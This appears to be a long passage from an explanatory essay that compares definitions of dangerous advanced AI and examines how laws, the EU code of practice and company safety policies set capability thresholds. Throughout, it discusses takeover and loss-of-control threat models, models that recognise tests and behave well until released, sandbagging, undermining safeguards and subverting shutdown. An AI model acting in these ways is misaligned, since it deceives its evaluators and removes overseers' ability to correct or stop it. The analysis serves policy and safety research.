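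The same records would be less useful for identifying an APS system. They would show everything an agent did, and perhaps the reasoning it wrote down, but an evaluator would still have to work out whether knowledge of power had shaped its plans. Even with the best access, people inside an AI company can't find out whether a system would be prepotent without knowing what everyone outside would do to stop it.

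## Did later researchers settle on shared properties or add more terms?

Later researchers did both. Since 2021, several groups have described dangerous AI as a combination of strong abilities and some kind of agency, much as Carlsmith did, but most have given the combination their own name. The public debate is still mostly about AGI and superintelligence.

### Sixty-nine terms

Maas's 2023 review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, is the best evidence of a crowded vocabulary. It covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, drawn from academic papers, white papers, technical reports and public forums. Maas wanted to map how people talk without judging which terms make sense, so the review includes contested, outdated and little-known ones.

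Some of the 69 terms describe events or political conditions, such as "stable totalitarianism" and "robot rights catastrophe", so they aren't all rival names for one thing. The count leaves out most names for the kinds of AI people want, such as "friendly AI" and "trustworthy AI".

AGI alone has about twenty of the definitions Maas lists, while prepotent AI, APS systems and PASTA have one each. A familiar term with many meanings probably causes more confusion than an unfamiliar term with one, because readers who first meet "APS system" know to look it up, but those who have seen "transformative AI" before may not notice that a new writer means something else by it. One definition restricts transformative AI to systems that fall short of superintelligence, while another covers any software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. A superintelligence that did this would be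 transformative only by the second definition.

The group of terms about scientific capabilities contains only PASTA and "scientist model", Cotra's name for systems like Alex. The group for hazardous capabilities is much larger. It includes prepotent AI, APS systems, "rogue AI", "runaway AI", "AI systems of concern" and "WIDGET", which stands for "Wildly Intelligent Device for Generalized Expertise and Technical Skills". Misaligned APS systems also had their own acronym, MAPS. The review expands PASTA as "process-automating science and technology", which differs slightly from Karnofsky's wording.

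Maas warns that if definitions are based on critical capabilities, regulators and the public may "simply drown in the range of terms". Naming each dangerous capability separately gives specialists in that danger a clear term, but everyone else has more terms to compare.

### What became of the three names

Later researchers have borrowed the ideas more readily than the names. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) combines agentic planning and strategic awareness with related ideas under the label "Property X". The paper uses a placeholder name because researchers had not agreed on what makes advanced AI dangerous.

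*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites Carlsmith's report and Critch and Krueger's together for risks closely associated with autonomous agents, although Critch and Krueger designed prepotence to apply whether or not there was an agent. The paper itself uses the terms "agentic AI", AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence).

Bengio and colleagues also propose a safer kind of system called "Scientist AI", which is supposed to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. The name is easy to confuse with Cotra's "scientist model", but that model, Alex, is a creative planner that eventually takes over in her scenario.

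The people who coined the three terms have also used other words. Krueger's later work with Kulveit and colleagues is about "gradual disempowerment", and in 2024 Critch wrote about humanity ceding control to "AGI", the term that "prepotence" was meant to improve on. These individual works don't show that either of them has given up "prepotent AI", but a new term is unlikely to spread if even its inventors don't use it consistently.

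### Five definitions side by side

The case that researchers converged is stronger if we compare the properties and ignore the names. Besides Property X, three later definitions can be compared with Carlsmith's.

Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars of agency": intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). They built partly on 2024 work by Krueger, who had earlier helped coin "prepotent AI", a term that avoids the concept of agency.

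*Keep the Future Human* (2023) locates the danger in AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. It suggests that "AGI" could stand for "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours defines dangerous AI by its long-term goals, situational awareness and highly advanced capabilities, and expects people to build AI with these properties.

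| Definition | Abilities | Goals and planning | Awareness | Freedom to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS system | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power | Makes and carries out plans using models of the world | Knows what gaining power would do, and plans with that knowledge | No separate condition |
| AI system of concern | High competence and generality | Agent-like behaviour and long-range planning | Strategic awareness, sometimes only within one domain | No separate condition |
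| Pillars of agency | Knowledge and the ability to reason with it | Prefers some outcomes to others | No separate condition | A wide range of possible actions |
| Autonomous general intelligence | Competent at cognitive tasks across many fields | Part of autonomy | Self-awareness is part of autonomy | Can act independently |
| Power-seeking AI | Highly advanced compared with humans and today's AI | Has long-term goals and carries out complex plans | Understands itself and the world around it | No separate condition |

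All five definitions combine strong abilities with goals, plans or independent action. By these definitions, a highly capable system with no aims is much less worrying than one that acts on its own. They would also exclude a machine that spreads like a virus without planning, though Critch and Krueger counted such a machine as prepotent.

This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent discoveries would be, because the researchers read each other's work. For example, Matteucci and colleagues cite earlier work for agentic planning and strategic awareness, and Bengio and colleagues cite Carlsmith. Still, people who knew the earlier arguments found this combination of properties useful enough to keep.

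### Generality comes back

Suppose an AI plans well, understands power and is better at hacking than any human, but can do little else. It meets Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, but it falls outside the danger zone in *Keep the Future Human* because it isn't general. Matteucci and colleagues would rate it less capable than an equally competent system with broader skills, since they measure capability by competence and generality together. 80,000 Hours also has much broader systems in mind, ones that could do much of the work of teachers, journalists, scientists and chief executives.

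The later definitions thus partly restore generality, which the people who coined the new terms had tried to do without. This makes some sense, because a car that drives better than any human but can do nothing else is unlikely to escape its owners' control. It couldn't deal with obstacles unrelated to driving. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is even less likely to escape.

How dangerous a system is depends more on what its skills let it do than on how many it has. A system skilled only at hacking could steal money or take over computers, and might use them to get what it can't make or do itself. Carlsmith's condition captures this better than a requirement for generality, although people can still disagree about which tasks bring significant power.

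### One word, several properties

"Strategic awareness" means different things in two of the definitions. Carlsmith requires awareness of the real world. Matteucci and colleagues describe it as understanding the world in terms of power and the capacity to influence outcomes, but they accept awareness within a limited domain when they apply the term.

We can see the difference in their ratings of seven systems for Property X:

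| System | Rating | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | None or low | No agency or long-term planning, and a narrow domain |
| Facial recognition | None or low | No agency or planning, but might model human emotions |
| Tesla's self-driving software | None or low | Short-term planning in a narrow domain |
| Simulated, evolving nematode worm | Low | Plans, but with very limited strategic awareness |
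| ChatGPT | Low to medium | No agency or planning, but might model its users' preferences |
| CICERO | Medium | Strategic planning within a restricted domain |
| Gato | High | Planning and strategic awareness within each of many domains |

CICERO plays the board game Diplomacy, and Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model, could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Gato's high rating is surprising, because a system can win at many video games without being able to predict what would happen if it resisted shutdown. Gato would almost certainly not meet Carlsmith's definition.

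Matteucci and colleagues admit that Property X has no agreed definition and that nobody can yet measure it directly. They still expect experts who rate systems for it to agree closely. The ratings in the table are their own and only illustrative, so they don't test that prediction. The case of Gato suggests that experts would first have to agree on what strategic awareness is.

80,000 Hours uses the term "situational awareness" for a different property, a strong understanding of oneself and the world together with the ability to get around obstacles. A system with this understanding could probably work out that power is useful, but the definition doesn't specifically mention that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues don't list situational awareness as a pillar, but they think it often emerges when a system has all three, because the system can then observe its surroundings, keep track of its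 goals and reason about both.

The conditions on goals differ even more. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts images into categories is not goal-directed if it is only trained to give accurate probabilities, but it has a preference if its designers give one category twice as much weight as another. Such a program does not plan, so it falls far short of Carlsmith's condition. 80,000 Hours sets a stricter condition than Carlsmith did in 2021 because it requires long-term goals.

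Researchers use "agency" itself in two ways. For Bengio and colleagues, it combines intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so an intelligent system with goals but no way to act is not an agent. Matteucci and colleagues treat agent-like behaviour as one part of Property X and keep general capability separate. A researcher who promised to build "non-agentic AI" might therefore lead another to expect the wrong safeguards.

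The baseline in the 80,000 Hours definition is also a problem. The definition requires abilities that are highly advanced "relative to today's systems", so the standard rises every time a company releases a better model, whereas Carlsmith's baseline is fixed at the world of 2021.

### Is it enough to remove one property?

If a danger requires several properties at once, designers might prevent it by leaving one out. This is the main practical advantage of defining dangerous AI by a combination of properties rather than by a single label like "superintelligence".

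Matteucci and colleagues compare AI with electricity generation. Capability corresponds to the amount of power generated, and Property X to carbon emissions. We can limit climate change by generating less power or by switching to cleaner sources. Perfect carbon capture, which corresponds to solving the alignment problem, would make both unnecessary. Until somebody solves that problem, Matteucci and colleagues would like governments to steer developers towards capable systems with little Property X.

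The comparison makes capability and Property X look more independent than they are. A solar farm can grow without starting to emit carbon, but Matteucci and colleagues expect more capable AI to have a fuller model of the world, which could increase its strategic awareness. They also expect a power-seeking system to try to become more capable. A developer who started with a capable system low in Property X might therefore struggle to keep it that way.

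Bengio and colleagues make the stronger claim that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so eliminating any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent and want many things, but can't act on the world.

But eliminating a pillar is much harder than reducing it. If danger were the product of the three, removing one would eliminate the danger, while halving one would only halve it. Affordances are especially hard to eliminate. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still influence the people who operate it, and that limiting an AI to the internet would hardly restrict it, since people can now lead organisations entirely remotely. Limiting a system's intelligence to one field also helps, but several narrow systems might collude.

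Scientist AI is designed to have no goals and very few affordances. Bengio and colleagues restrict both because agency comes in degrees and one safeguard might fail. The system combines a world model, which generates explanations for what people have observed, with an inference machine, which uses those explanations to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. Each question has only one correct probability according to the world model, so a fully trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world, though a real system would only approximate this.

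Bengio and colleagues also describe how a user could put the missing pillar back and turn Scientist AI into an agent, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding in the results. Carlsmith's definition has the same difficulty with an obedient hacking system whose human operators supply the strategy. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but say technical safeguards won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

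Removing goals would prevent only some catastrophes, even if it worked perfectly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could still ask a system without goals to help design a bioweapon. Removing goals also wouldn't stop gradual disempowerment, which obedient tools could cause too. The claim about the three pillars is therefore plausible for AI that turns against its operators, but it doesn't apply to everything "prepotent" was meant to cover.

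The two groups also seem to disagree about how much we would lose. Matteucci and colleagues expect AI with little Property X to help with drugs, materials and fusion power, but they list autonomous scientific discovery among the activities that restrictions would affect most. Bengio and colleagues say that an AI doesn't need human-like agency to generate good hypotheses or design experiments. Both could be right, since Scientist AI is meant to help human scientists, who would still decide what to investigate and run the experiments, so it wouldn't be PASTA.

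### Exact terms or different terms for different people?

*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* argued for more exact terms in 2020, with prepotent AI as one of its models. To show how a vague term can cause trouble, it quotes Critch, who said that before 2018 it was hard to talk about bad outcomes from AI, so people who were worried about extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism. Some of them then began to say that self-driving cars had little to do with AI safety, which is confusing because the cars are AI and the aim is to stop them crashing.

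Critch proposed "existential safety" for preventing extinction and "societal-scale risks" for other very bad outcomes. *The Need for Better Terminology* concedes that even "extinction" can be ambiguous. If every human were replaced by a digital copy of their own mind, it would be debatable whether humanity had died out. But "extinction" is still far less ambiguous than "AI safety", so the new terms are an improvement.

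Maas is more accepting of varied definitions because people define AI for different purposes. Engineers want to know what to build, social scientists want to understand its effects, and regulators need to know which systems their rules cover, so a definition that is useful to one group may be useless to another. The choice of definition can also influence what people notice. Maas cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to favour definitions based on what a system technically does, while policymakers more often favour comparisons with humans. Krafft and colleagues suggested that the policymakers' preference might lead them to concentrate on future threats.

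These positions are compatible as long as each group talks mostly to itself. An engineer and a regulator can use different terms and both be exact, but the difference becomes a problem when the regulator wants to use the engineer's forecast. According to Sarma and colleagues, much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differences in definition, and decision-makers should treat AGI as a family of related concepts. Their list of AGI definitions includes one based on AI's effect on the whole economy, an idea that Cotra's forecasting model had called transformative AI. AGI, the older term, has therefore come to include one of the terms meant to replace it. Maas also accepts that the field may eventually have to commit to some terms deliberately.

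In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say that "AGI" is not a very useful term and name three specific capabilities instead. But they keep "superintelligence", which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Their argument helps explain why they need both kinds of term. They worry that terrorists might use AI to create bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, which would only require an AI that is good at virology or hacking. They also worry that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could speed up all its military research and dominate its rivals. No single skill would obviously have that effect, so they use a word for overwhelming ability in general.

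The word "superintelligence" is less suited to the policy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. They think countries can deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects that would upset the balance of power. A country would have to recognise such a project before it produced a superintelligence, so rivals would need to agree on some earlier sign. A definition that refers to nearly all cognitive tasks doesn't supply one.

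Seven months later, Hendrycks returned to AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tried to make the term measurable. Its 33 authors included Schmidt, Bengio and Steve Omohundro, whose work underlies the hypothesis of instrumental convergence. The framework scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Sarma and colleagues note that it revealed very uneven abilities, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory.

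Someone can consistently call a term unhelpful and then try to repair it, but the attempt suggests that even people who dislike the word find it hard to leave to others. The score also measures cognitive ability, not whether a system plans with an understanding of power, which was Carlsmith's concern. A system with a bad memory for some things might still be an excellent hacker.

### Why the old words survived

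Maas observes that terms such as AGI and superintelligence have the longest history and the greatest visibility of those in the review. People can also picture what these terms describe, a machine like a human or one much cleverer, whereas "prepotent AI" has to be explained first.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) recounts how a group of researchers, including the future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, discussed AGI as the title for a book. They liked the term because it resembled "general intelligence", the quality that psychologists associate with IQ tests, and only later realised that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article. They never settled on a precise definition. The paper also introduces "Human-Capable AGI", or HCAGI, for systems that can do everything people can do with their intelligence, and calls the new term "somewhat ugly".

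Companies' use of the terms probably matters more than the terms' history. When AI companies say they are pursuing AGI or superintelligence, journalists and politicians have to use the same words to report on them. No large company has a similar reason to advertise that it is building an APS system, since the term comes from an argument that such systems might take over.

Lately the companies have been shifting from the term AGI to superintelligence. *Pathways to AGI* notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, increasingly describes the goal as superintelligence, and that Microsoft has adopted the phrase "humanist superintelligence" for very advanced AI that remains "in service of people". One likely reason is that AGI no longer sounds like a distant, ambitious goal if some people think current models already qualify.

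Opponents have also adopted the term "superintelligence". In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a pause in training the most powerful models, organised a "Statement on Superintelligence" that called for a prohibition. A public campaign against "misaligned prepotent AI" would have been difficult, because few people had heard of it and no company had promised to build it. But Microsoft uses "superintelligence" for a technology that people would control, while the campaigners fear one that nobody could control, so both sides can use the word for years without finding out whether they mean the same thing.

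## Can a law or a company policy be built on such definitions?

Companies and campaigners can use "superintelligence" in different senses, but a court has to settle on one to decide whether somebody broke a law. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) drew on European and American law to work out the requirements for a legal definition.

A legal definition should not be overinclusive, covering things that don't need regulating, because EU law forbids measures that go further than their purpose requires. Nor should it be underinclusive, leaving out things that do need regulating, because the law would then fail to achieve its purpose. It also has to be precise and understandable, since people are entitled to know what the law requires of them. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".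 Schuett adds that good drafting requires a definition to be practicable, so that officials can apply it easily with the information they usually have, and flexible, so that it still works after the technology changes.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* mentions another demand, that developers be able to tell whether the law covers their system before they release it, and ideally before they build it. This is unusually hard for AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The demands can also conflict. For example, a limit on computing power is precise and easy to check in advance, but it goes out of date.

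Schuett argues that no law should rest on the term "artificial intelligence", because it also covers harmless game-playing programs. Lawmakers should instead name the source of the risk, which might be a technical method, a use or a capability. Schuett rates capability definitions as precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, but both overinclusive and underinclusive. For example, industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, but they hardly need the same rules. Combining elements helps, as in a rule that applies only to police facial recognition systems trained with a particular method.

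The APS definition combines elements in this way. But Schuett had in mind simple capabilities that a system either has or lacks, such as moving physical objects or making decisions without human involvement. The favourable ratings don't apply to capabilities like strategic awareness.

### Scoring the three terms

The scores below assume that the law's purpose is to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. They are partly subjective, as Schuett admits similar scores are.

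| Requirement | Prepotent AI | APS system | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out harmless systems | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Includes the dangerous ones | No | Partly | No |
| Precise | No | No | Partly |
| Understandable | Partly | No | Yes |
| Practicable | No | No | Partly |
| Flexible | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Clear in advance | No | No | No |

The definition of prepotent AI does best at excluding harmless systems. Some prepotent systems might be benevolent, but any government would want to examine a system that nobody could ever stop. The definition is also flexible, because it isn't tied to a particular technology and depends on how well people can defend themselves. But it excludes a superintelligence that obeys only a dictator. A regulator would also have to predict how the whole world would respond to a system in order to apply the definition. A ban on deploying prepotent AI would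 be useless if the regulator recognised a system as prepotent only after it was deployed, since by definition nobody could then stop it.

The word "prepotent" might also cause trouble, because in ordinary English it just means very powerful. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that courts in many countries read legal terms according to their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean by them. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by writing out Critch and Krueger's definition in full, but a judge would still have to decide what counts as changing the Earth as much as humanity has.

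The APS definition is deliberately overinclusive. Carlsmith could set a low capability bar because later premises in his argument dealt with the systems that met the definition but weren't very dangerous. A ban based on the definition alone would outlaw those systems too.

The planning and awareness conditions are the main reason the APS definition isn't practicable. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that each element of a legal definition should correspond to something people can observe or document. Examiners can observe whether a system hacks better than the best humans, but they can't easily observe whether it chooses its actions using an accurate understanding of what having power would lead to. Carlsmith and Garfinkel discussed what planning is in long written comments and didn't agree, and in court each side would hire its own expert to argue the question.

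Another difficulty is that Carlsmith measures capabilities against the world of 2021. A law that kept this baseline would cover more systems every year, including some that better defences had made harmless, but if the baseline updated automatically, the law's meaning would change without a vote.

PASTA is the easiest of the three to explain to a non-expert. An inspector could also make progress in checking for it by using work records to see which research tasks people still do. But "essentially all" the work is a very high standard, so a law based on PASTA would allow an AI that could do 99% of research, or one that was superhuman only at virology.

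A law against PASTA would also leave it unclear who had broken it. Schuett distinguishes what a law regulates from whom it regulates, and Karnofsky allows PASTA to consist of many systems with different makers. Suppose four companies sell research tools that together do everything except check papers for errors, and a fifth company releases a program that does this well. PASTA now exists, but the fifth company has only made an error checker, and the other four have done nothing new. None of them could have known that its product would be part of an illegal system.

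### Two bad proxies

Lawmakers usually can't write the danger itself into a law, so they write in something easier to check that they hope accompanies the danger. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where this substitute fails to match the danger, either because lawmakers misunderstood the technology or because it changed.

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" to keep its adversaries from getting enough computing power for military purposes. The limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) was precise, and an exporter could check it before shipping. But computers were improving quickly. If their speed doubles every two years, an ordinary machine is 32 times as fast after a decade, so a limit that once singled out powerful computers soon applies to office equipment. The government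 had to revise the threshold six times within ten years. Even so, the controls became less and less effective, and they may have harmed national security by holding back American companies.

The Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s failed in a different way. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send a nuclear weapon through space and bring it down before it completed an orbit, so strictly speaking the weapon was never in orbit.

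The export limit failed because the technology moved past it, and the same could happen to any AI law based on the amount of computation used in training. Someone had a reason to design around the treaty wording, and a law against "agentic planning" would invite the same response. A company could divide planning among several programs, as in Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive, and argue that none of them planned anything. Carlsmith's definition covers this case by counting the programs as one system, but a court would have to agree on where the system began and ended.

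### What AI companies wrote into their own policies

AI companies face a similar drafting problem when they promise to take precautions with dangerous models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all use capability thresholds, which are levels of a specified ability at which the company requires extra safeguards. The companies revise these policies often, but the 2025 versions show how each approached the two dangers most relevant to PASTA and APS systems.

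| Company | Automated AI research | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher"; at a higher level, can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | No separate threshold, but a model that reaches the lower research threshold triggers a duty to address the risk of misaligned goals |
| OpenAI | "High" if it helps each researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant"; "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research | No threshold; self-replication and undermining safeguards are topics for further research |
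| Google DeepMind | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at a similar cost | Has enough situational awareness and stealth that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" |

The research thresholds describe a small part of PASTA. They cover one field, and Anthropic's lower threshold covers only its most junior researchers. This makes them much easier to test. A company can give a model the tasks it would give a new employee and see how many it completes, which it can't do with "all of science". The thresholds should also give earlier warning, because AI will presumably be able to replace a junior researcher before it can replace every scientist. A company can also match its precautions to the ability, for instance by protecting a model more carefully against theft if it would help a rival build better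 AI.

But an AI that can do a junior researcher's job isn't dangerous for that reason alone. It might be obedient, and it might be unable to do anything except AI research. The thresholds are proxies for what might come next, either a rapid series of better models or a model that has many chances to sabotage the work. Anthropic's policy made the connection explicit by requiring the company to address misaligned goals once a model reached the research threshold. The company therefore didn't have to detect such goals before acting. This approach would fail if a model could deceive its developers before it could do competent research.

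OpenAI's policy shows most clearly what the companies gave up. OpenAI set thresholds only for risks that met several conditions, including that it could measure the relevant capability. Biological weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI set no thresholds for self-replication, deliberately doing badly on tests, or undermining safeguards, and left them for further study. These are close to what Carlsmith worried about, and a rule that depends on measurement will tend to leave them out because a system with these abilities is hard to measure.

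Google DeepMind came closest to the APS definition, since its threshold combines a system's knowledge of its own situation with the ability to get around oversight. Because it is difficult to prove what a model is planning, the threshold depends on what the company can rule out, so uncertainty is a reason for more safeguards. But the company decides when it is confident enough to rule something out, and a model that recognises a test can make the company overconfident.

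Dividing the danger into separate abilities has another drawback, because Carlsmith's argument is about abilities, planning and awareness in combination. A model might stay just below a company's thresholds for hacking and research but be more dangerous than one that passes a single threshold, because it can combine those abilities in one plan. The thresholds also apply to one company's models at a time, so a company can't use them to detect an economy of many ordinary systems that gradually makes people unnecessary.

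Exact wording hasn't removed the need for judgement either. "Dramatic acceleration" is open to interpretation, and METR still had doubts about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. A company can at least resolve such doubts by adopting the extra safeguards anyway, which costs money but carries no criminal penalty.

### Banning agents that plan far ahead

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a legal ban on building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period.

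They wanted a ban, not just a requirement to pass safety tests, because they thought no test of such an agent could be both safe and informative. If the examiners keep the agent confined, it may detect that it is being tested and behave well until it is released. If they give it a real opportunity to take power, the test itself is dangerous. The same objection applies to the companies' thresholds, which rely on tests.

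The word "designed" makes this definition more practical than Carlsmith's. Regulators could look at how developers trained a system and what they rewarded it for, which developers know before they start, instead of having to discover whether the finished system plans. The definition also drops strategic awareness, presumably because a capable agent that plans far enough ahead would have reason to learn about power.

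The word "designed" leaves a gap in such a definition. A developer might train a model only on short tasks and find that it makes long plans anyway. Or a company might reward a model for results over a week, run it for a year, and say that it never designed the model to plan for the long term. Similarly, a weapon that travels only part of an orbit could escape a ban on placing weapons in orbit.

On its own, the definition also covers harmless systems, such as software that schedules deliveries for the next five years. Cohen and colleagues therefore limited the ban to dangerously capable agents. They suggested that regulators identify these partly by the resources needed to build them, such as computing power. A limit on computing power would need regular revision, like the one on exported computers, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

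### Loss of control in the EU's code of practice

The European Union also uses a computing threshold, but relies on it less. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change the number without a new law. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies that build such models a voluntary way to show they are meeting their obligations under the Act.

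Loss of control is one of four risks that every company following this part of the code must assess. The code describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among its possible sources. The description resembles prepotence because it is about whether people can stop the system, but it doesn't require the system to transform the Earth. The list of sources is closer to Carlsmith's concerns.

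This wording would be far too vague for a criminal law. It works better here because the computing threshold determines which models the code covers, and loss of control is one of the risks a company must then investigate. A developer can't avoid that investigation by arguing that its model has no real plans. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork.

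But the code leaves much of the difficult drafting to the companies. For each danger, they set their own risk levels, which must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable. European regulators can question those decisions, but they start from the company's thresholds.

### A ban on "precursors" to superintelligence

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain has a similar aim. The American bill has little chance of passing in the current Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

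According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill counts a system as artificial superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion is close to the outcome Carlsmith feared. It doesn't require the system to have that outcome as its own goal, so it would also cover an obedient machine that could disempower humanity on somebody's orders. But nobody can safely test for this ability by letting a system use it.

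Small changes in wording make a large difference. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording would have prohibited AGI as many people understand it, as well as superintelligence. The summary also gave "undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity, although a successful disinformation campaign might undermine a government without disempowering anyone else.

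The bill also prohibits systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

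Schuett had recommended much the same approach, suggesting that lawmakers might define abilities that could lead to general intelligence, such as recursive self-improvement, because a legal definition of general intelligence itself would be too vague. A precursor is easier to describe than superintelligence. A ban on it would also take effect while people could still enforce it, so the bill avoids the main problem with a ban on prepotent AI.

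Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement, in a September press release, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Reason concedes it is debatable whether the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic amounts to "greatly" accelerating research. But "greatly" doesn't modify "automate" in the bill, so automation alone would be enough.

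Whether Reason is right depends on how much of the research a system has to automate. If automating any part is enough, the bill covers today's coding agents, and arguably much older software that chose a model's settings automatically. If a system must automate all of the research, no current system qualifies. The press release suggests that the sponsors intended the broader meaning, but a court would give more weight to the text of the law. The bill leaves the key verb undefined, which is a serious flaw because its meaning could decide whether a whole industry is legal.

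The penalties make the flaw worse, because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that the criminal provisions apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer who trains a large model can't be sure which abilities it will have. If the model turns out to be good at AI research, a prosecutor could argue that the developer knew this might happen and went ahead anyway.

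The sponsors' case for the bill suggests that they would accept much of Reason's objection but not see it as a problem. They think current AI is already dangerous enough to justify stopping. In a statement that Stan quotes, Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake rather than slow down a little. Casar said that models had already become too powerful to control properly. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the aim as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Some AI company employees agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, told the Associated Press that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

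A separate part of the bill covers existing AI much more clearly. It would immediately pause work on advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The bill's official summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU uses essentially the same threshold to impose duties to assess and report, rather than to pause work. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than three years ago, in 2023, took about twice this much computation, so the pause would apply even to models no more advanced than GPT-4.

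If current AI is too dangerous to develop further, a pause that covers it is not overinclusive, because Schuett's test compares a definition with the purpose of the law. The sponsors and their critics disagree about what that purpose should be. This defence works better for the pause than for the precursor ban, because the pause is temporary and has a clear limit that developers can check beforehand. The precursor ban could imprison people for crossing a limit they couldn't identify, even if they shared the sponsors' purpose.

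According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, so a company might be able to keep its model by removing the forbidden trait. That could work for some kinds of hacking. But AI research relies heavily on ordinary programming and mathematics, so a model that could no longer help with AI research might be of little use for anything else.

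In an interview released on 11 November, Casar also called for a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. Asked how it would work, he referred to the broader bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it. Schuett's definition, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", would not help much, because it also covers AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

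OpenAI's 2025 policy sets a more specific standard. AI can reach its "Critical" level by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. A regulator could check this against a company's records, but a ban based on it would take effect only after AI had been rapidly improving itself for months. AI can also reach the level by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent". This test could give earlier warning, but a court would have to decide what counts as superhuman research.
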